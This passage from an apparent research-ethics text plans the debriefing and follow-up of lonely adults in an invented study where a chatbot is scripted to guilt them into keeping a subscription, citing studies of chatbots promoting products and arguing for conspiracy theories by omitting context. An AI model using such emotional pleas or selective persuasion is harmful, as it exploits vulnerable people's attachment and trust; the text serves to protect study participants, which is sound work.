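The observed rate is almost the same in all three rows, so it is weak evidence of the true rate. An acceptable study that stops by bad luck would appear, on average, about four times as dangerous as it is. Studies that continue tend to look safer than they are. If the true rate is 20%, those that pass the first review have an average observed rate of only about 12% at that point, so the board shouldn't treat a pass as strong evidence of safety.

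Stopping early also leaves the main question unanswered. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error on the plea's effect on cancellations is about 31 percentage points, compared with 11 in the full study. Stopping early because the plea seemed to work very well would similarly exaggerate its effect, since the team would be more likely to stop when chance had inflated it.

The team should still stop the study if people are being hurt. It should publish the results, including the stopping rule and the number of reviews, and use a statistical method that corrects for those reviews. Otherwise another team may try the same plea on another group of lonely people without knowing what happened in the first study.

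## Debriefing participants and following them up

People leave the study with false beliefs, whether it stops early or runs to the end. A woman who kept the subscription may think the chatbot would have been heartbroken without her, and that she has spent part of her bonus. The team has to correct these beliefs, deal with any distress, and check later that neither has come back.

### The tasks of a debriefing

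Researchers often treat debriefing as a single announcement, but it involves several tasks, and a team can succeed at one and fail at another.

| Task | In the invented study | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the deception | Say that the chatbot had instructions to stop people cancelling | She doesn't read or take in the explanation |
| Correct false beliefs | Explain that nobody suffers if she cancels | She understands, but still feels that the chatbot needs her |
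| Repair mood and self-regard | Ask how she feels and talk about it | She decides that she is gullible |
| Offer withdrawal of data | Delete her chats and answers if she wishes | She says yes to everything to please the caller |
| Arrange help | Book a call with a clinician or charity | She gets a phone number and never uses it |

*Honesty in Human Subject Research* cites a similar list, which also includes justifying the deception to participants. It argues that debriefing can't solve the problem of dishonesty, because nobody can consent to a deception afterwards. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* also says that debriefing may ease harm but can't undo deception, and it treats hiding the possibility of harm as a separate problem. The invented team's consent form addresses that separate problem by warning participants of possible harm, but the team still owes them an explanation.

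### Beliefs that survive correction

People can accept that they were misled and still believe what they concluded from the false information. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, an unfamiliar task, and gave them false scores. According to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, the scores were 10, 17 or 24 out of 25. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the scores at random. The students accepted this, but the scores still influenced how they rated their own ability. The scores also still influenced how observers rated the students' ability, even though the observers had watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing.

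One plausible reason is that a student who gets a high score looks for an explanation, such as being good at reading people, and still believes it after learning that the score was false. A fuller debriefing, which described how such impressions persist after the evidence for them is discredited, generally removed students' false beliefs about themselves. The invented team should do the same. A participant may have told herself that she kept the subscription because she is loyal, or because she is weak, and she could go on believing either after learning that the plea was scripted.

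Standard debriefings can also fail to correct beliefs about the world. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) showed some participants misinformation about Covid vaccines. Compared with people who saw unrelated content, vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among those who saw the misinformation without a debriefing, and 8.4 points higher among those who then received a standard debriefing. The debriefing seemed to remove 5.9 points, but the true effect could be anything from nothing to about 13 points. Standard debriefings worked better on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in each hemisphere.

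Clayton and colleagues then tried a stronger debriefing. Immediately after measuring participants' beliefs, they showed them a detailed fact-check and had them click a button affirming that they knew they had seen false information. In two experiments with 4,772 people in total, this improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale. The standard debriefing had no detectable effect, so debriefing people early was not enough by itself. The researchers did not test how long the improvement lasted, and some people may have rated the claim as false because they had just clicked a button agreeing that it was.

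Choices can also persist after debriefing. In a shopping experiment similar to the subscription study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote a random fifth of the books, 61.2% of participants chose one of them, compared with 22.4% of those using an ordinary search page. Participants could then keep their book or take $1, and they made that choice again after learning which books the researchers had promoted. Only about 35% kept the book the first time. In the groups whose chatbot promoted certain books, the share then fell by about 5 points, so roughly six out of seven people who had wanted their book still wanted it.

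That may not mean the debriefing failed, since the researchers picked the promoted books at random and many people may have ended up with one they liked. But a team can't assume that people will reverse a decision just because they now know how a chatbot influenced it. The hypothetical team should itself cancel the extra feature for everyone, then ask participants whether they want to reconsider any subscriptions of their own.

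### What a slow, personal debriefing can do

The most encouraging results come from *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that gave people false childhood memories. The study involved 123 adults and a relative of each, usually their mother. The researchers interviewed each participant twice by video about three true stories from their childhood and an invented one about getting lost in a shopping centre. By the end, 14% said they remembered getting lost and another 52% believed it had happened.

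The interviewer explained, slowly and sympathetically, that one event was false, and asked the participant to guess which. She said the research team had invented it, so that participants wouldn't blame their mothers, and described how easily memories go wrong. Immediately afterwards, only 7% believed the story. Three days later, 8% of the 101 people who replied did. False memories faded more slowly, from 14% to 11% and then 6%, and most people who still had one no longer believed it.

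An investigator who hadn't interviewed the participants sent the follow-up survey, so participants were less likely to give an answer just to please someone they had come to like. The researchers also gave everyone two chances to withdraw their data, one in the interview and one in the survey. The invented team should copy both ideas.

But three days is a short follow-up. Greene and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Oeberst and colleagues in which about a quarter of participants still accepted or remembered an invented event a year later, despite a full debriefing. Some of those events, such as running away from home, may really have happened.

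Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed 1,547 people for a week after showing them fake news about Covid and explaining that each story was false. On average, people believed the stories less than before, and there was no sign that the stories still affected their health plans. But some people kept believing one story, which linked the programmers of a contact-tracing app to a data scandal. Even after a final debriefing, 11.5% said that they both remembered and believed it, and another 10% believed it without remembering it. The title therefore slightly overstates the result. Debriefing worked for most people, but a team working with vulnerable participants also has to identify those who still believe the false information.

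Debriefing may correct participants' beliefs more easily than it repairs their mood. In a doctoral dissertation, Miketta describes a virtual ball game in which the other players exclude the participant, a standard way to make people feel rejected. Exclusion worsened people's mood, and even the supposedly most effective kind of debriefing didn't improve it. The effects lasted several hours after the session. A lonely person who feels rejected by a chatbot at noon may still feel bad that evening, even if she understands that the rejection was scripted.

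### Correcting beliefs that a chatbot has argued for

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a correction designed for AI manipulation. Across four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. Some then talked to a chatbot that argued for the theory, and others to one that argued against it.

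In the first three experiments, everyone who had heard the case for the theory was debriefed in two stages. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a new copy of the AI, which was given the whole earlier conversation and the first copy's instructions, and was told to find and rebut each false claim. The table gives these participants' results.

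| Change in belief, out of 100 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | Ordinary GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After the chatbot argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| From start to finish | −5.8 | −3.2 |

The rows don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first one for people's starting beliefs. In both experiments, people ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. One participant was unsure whether the government controls people with chemical trails from aircraft. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the second.

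These effects are large, but the researchers took the last rating in the same sitting, so they followed the correction for minutes rather than weeks. They also gave nobody the written disclosure alone, so we can't tell how much the second conversation added. Some people may have lowered their ratings because the researchers had just told them they had been misled.

The correction also targeted false claims, but a chatbot can mislead people without making any. In the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate, because it could select true facts and leave out their context. A debriefing should therefore explain what the chatbot left out as well as what it made up. Participants' trust in AI also rose after a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, so the invented team should ask about trust in chatbots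 when it checks whether a debriefing worked.

Akbulut and colleagues ended their DeepMind experiments with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. A quiz works well for catching people who skipped or misunderstood the explanation. But it tests only what they know, and the students in the experiment with suicide notes could have passed one while still overrating themselves. The team should also ask about feelings, with questions such as "If you stopped using this chatbot tomorrow, would you feel that you had let it down?"

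### What to say to the 300 lonely adults

A plea is harder to correct than a conspiracy theory because it contains few factual claims to check. Participants also need to hear the explanation from a person, because someone who has just been misled by a chatbot has no reason to trust another chatbot.

The caller could first tell her that the chatbot was following instructions, that it doesn't need her, and that she will receive the full $10. He can then explain why the team did this, read out the plea and ask whether she remembers it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found that naming a tactic can help people make sense of it. When the study's software labelled a chatbot's manipulative messages during a conversation, people's beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden aim. In interviews about an early version, one person said the labels explained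 a pressure they had felt but couldn't identify. A detailed panel listing every tactic overwhelmed people, and they rarely used it.

The caller should therefore discuss one or two messages rather than send her an annotated transcript. Rereading her replies might embarrass her, so he should ask first. Smith and colleagues also cite research in which disclosure backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. He can guard against this by asking her to explain the study back to him and listening for signs that she still feels obliged to the chatbot.

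The people who talked to the neutral chatbot need a debriefing too, because the team also misled them about the bonus and is about to take their chatbot away.

### Shame, and whether silence would be kinder

Learning about the plea during debriefing may hurt participants more than the plea itself did. Yu and colleagues note that older people often hide having fallen for a scam because they are ashamed or fear that others will doubt their ability to live independently. A lonely participant may be more ashamed of having cared about the chatbot than of having paid for it.

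The team can honestly tell her that it doesn't know whether the plea changed her decision. Suppose that 46% of the manipulative group keep the subscription, compared with 30% of the neutral group. If the plea put nobody off, then

30 ÷ 46 ≈ 65%

of those who kept it after hearing the plea would have kept it anyway. The team can show that the plea worked on the group, but it can't identify the individuals who gave in. The caller should say so, and shouldn't tell anyone that she "fell for it".

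A participant who enjoyed the conversations and noticed nothing wrong could go home happy if nobody told him about the script. *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?*, a randomised trial, found no evidence that debriefing did harm by revealing that researchers had infringed people's rights. But its participants had faced no other risk, and some never read the debriefing. The paper also cites a study in which about 70% of students took a practical view of such infringements, while about 30% might be offended, a few of them deeply.

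People who have talked to an AI companion for weeks may react more strongly to a debriefing. When the 22 participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* learned of their chatbot's hidden strategies after a month, some felt empowered, but others were disenchanted.

Researchers should still tell participants about the deception by default. A participant who isn't told is left believing that a chatbot needs her, and a commercial app could exploit that belief the next day. She may also read about the study later, with nobody there to answer her questions. The consent form promised an explanation, so withholding it would deceive her again, this time without her consent.

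An exception to debriefing is reasonable if a participant has forgotten the whole study and would find the explanation frightening. The Common Rule leaves some room for this because it requires researchers to give participants further information only "whenever appropriate". A clinician from outside the team should make the decision and record the reasons, so that researchers can't use the exception to avoid an awkward conversation.

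### Adapting the debriefing to other groups

People with cognitive impairment may remember the plea but forget the correction. Greene and Murphy describe a similar pattern, the sleeper effect, in which a false claim stays in memory while the warning attached to it fades. They found no sign of it in their participants' plans about their health, but they had recruited readers of a news website, not people with dementia.

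For someone with memory problems, the team should prepare a single page in large print that begins, "The study is over. You don't owe the chatbot anything." The page shouldn't repeat the chatbot's plea, which might be the only part she remembers. A researcher should go through the page with her, and again the next day and a week later. With her permission, a carer should keep a copy and tell the team if she mentions the chatbot or tries to pay for it.

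A child needs an explanation in words that fit their age, such as "We told the computer to try to trick you. It tricks grown-ups too, and you did nothing wrong." The researcher should then ask the child to say what happened in their own words, because a young child may conclude that all computers lie, or that they failed a test. Parents should hear the explanation on the same day and be advised not to tease or scold the child. If the parents knew about the deception from the start, the child may be angry with them for keeping the secret, so the researcher should tell the child that the deception was the team's idea. A teenager should also have a chance to ask questions alone.

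Someone with clinical training should debrief a distressed participant by phone, because a web page is not enough. The caller should ask how she is before revealing anything, and stop if she becomes overwhelmed. If she is in acute crisis, her safety comes first and the team can delay the explanation for a few days, but they should set a new date and make sure she has no more contact with the chatbot. If she has mistaken the chatbot's sympathy for treatment, the caller should arrange real care before ending the call, because she is about to lose something she thought was helping.

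### Ending an attachment to the chatbot

Lonely people may fully accept the debriefing explanation and still miss the chatbot. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analyses about 800 posts from five Reddit forums in which people described losing an AI companion, either because a company changed, closed or restricted it, or because they gave it up themselves.

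People who thought of the companion as a person, with a name and a gender, tended to describe more intense grief. Those who believed they could get it back often kept trying. One user repeatedly fed old conversations into a new chatbot, watched it fail, and described being unable to stop "this cyclical sequence of pain". People who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on it and move on. Those who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, though one married man who deleted an app because it was taking over his life wrote that he felt empty and broken.

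People who grieve are probably more likely to post than people who don't, so these accounts can't show how common such grief is. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose designs for better endings, including a companion with a fixed lifespan that users know about from the start, but the designs are untested illustrations. Their advice fits a research study well because the team knows the end date before anyone begins.

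The invented team should end the contact in steps. The consent form already says that participants can't keep the chatbot, and the screen should remind them at every session when the contact will end, with a message such as "You have one more conversation after this." After the debriefing, each participant could choose whether to have one short farewell conversation within the next week. The chatbot would not be instructed to keep the participant from leaving, and its last message would thank them without claiming to be sad. It also shouldn't be cold, since participants in the British trial of friendly and unfriendly chatbots most disliked parting from the coldest version.

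The farewell gives the participant one more reason to feel attached, so it should be optional, and the ethics board should approve it with the rest of the plan. After the farewell, the team should close the account permanently, because leaving it open but silent would encourage her to keep checking it. If she asks for a copy of her conversations, she should get one, along with a warning that some people have used such records to try to rebuild a companion.

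The team also has to replace some of the contact the participant had with the chatbot. It should arrange for the befriending charity to call her during the same week, rather than leave her to get in touch. The researchers should gradually reduce how often they call her themselves, since their calls may matter to her as much as the chatbot did.

### The delayed debriefing at Rush University

The Rush scam experiment on older people shows that a debriefing can be long delayed if it depends on everything going to plan. The researchers made the last calls from their fake agency in November 2021, and intended to follow them with a discussion and a talk on fraud by a representative of an investor education charity. The pandemic disrupted this plan, and Yu and colleagues still described the debriefing as "in process" when they published their results on 22 September 2023, 22 months after the last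 calls.

Given the participants' ages, some had probably died without learning that the agency wasn't real. The delay also affected the 441 people who neither answered nor called the fake agency back. They had been sent two letters about a possible breach of their account, and 63 of them had dementia.

The pandemic doesn't fully excuse the delay. It had begun more than a year and a half before the first letters went out, so the researchers could have foreseen that talks to groups of very old people might be impossible. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which *Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes, researchers should explain a deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection. For Rush, that would have been the end of 2021.

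The invented team can avoid the same failure with three rules.

- **Prepare a substitute.** Before the first session, the team should have a second trained caller and a printed explanation ready in case the first caller is ill or the phone system fails. The letter should not mention loneliness, in case someone else opens it.
- **Debrief people who drop out.** Pressing the exit button should bring up three sentences saying that the chatbot was following a script, that leaving hurts nobody and that full payment is on its way. A person should then phone, because some people won't read the page.
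- **Set a deadline.** Everyone should have a live debriefing on the day of their last session, or within 48 hours of leaving early. If the team can't reach someone, it should send the letter within a week and tell the ethics board. If five debriefings are overdue, nobody new should start.

An early debriefing has scientific drawbacks. Participants may tell others about the plea, and the team can no longer find out how long its effect would have lasted without a correction. The team can ask participants to keep the details to themselves until the study ends, but it shouldn't leave a lonely person deceived for a month to see whether she is still paying.

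### A follow-up schedule

The team should use the same schedule for both groups, including people who leave early. A clinician should approve the thresholds, which are judgements like the earlier ones.

| When | What the team does and measures | What triggers further help |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Live debriefing, distress from 0 to 10, explanation in her own words | Distress of 7 or more, or 4 points above her starting level: a clinician phones that day |
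| Next morning | Phone call about mood and sleep | Distress still raised: a clinician phones that day |
| Day 3 | Short survey from someone she hasn't met, with a second offer to withdraw data | She still thinks the chatbot needs her: a second live explanation |
| Day 10 | Phone call after the farewell conversation, about missing the chatbot and using others | She is searching for it or trying to recreate it: a clinician phones within two days |
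| One month | PHQ-9, three-item loneliness scale, spending on companion apps, time with other people | PHQ-9 up by 5 or more, or loneliness up by 2 or more: a clinician phones and offers a referral |
| Six months | The same measures, plus whether she regrets taking part | The same rises, or lasting shame or distrust that she wants help with |

If a participant mentions suicidal thoughts at any stage, a clinician should call them the same day. The team should offer help even if the cause seems to be something other than the experiment, such as a bereavement, because it asked how the participant was and now knows about the suicidal thoughts.

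If the debriefing removed the plea's effect, the two groups should be about equally likely to feel that they let the chatbot down or to keep paying for other companion apps. But the study is too small to measure any difference precisely, and it could easily miss a leftover effect of 8 points, like the one after the standard vaccine debriefing.

Missing answers are a bigger danger, because the people who feel worst may be the least likely to reply. Greene and colleagues heard from 82% of their participants after three days. In Greene and Murphy's much larger online study, 41% of the original participants completed the survey a week later, partly because only just over half had given a valid email address. The invented team should collect two ways to reach each person at enrolment and pay for every follow-up separately. If a participant misses two calls in a row and has agreed to this step,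 the team should contact the friend she named at the start and ask only whether the participant is all right.
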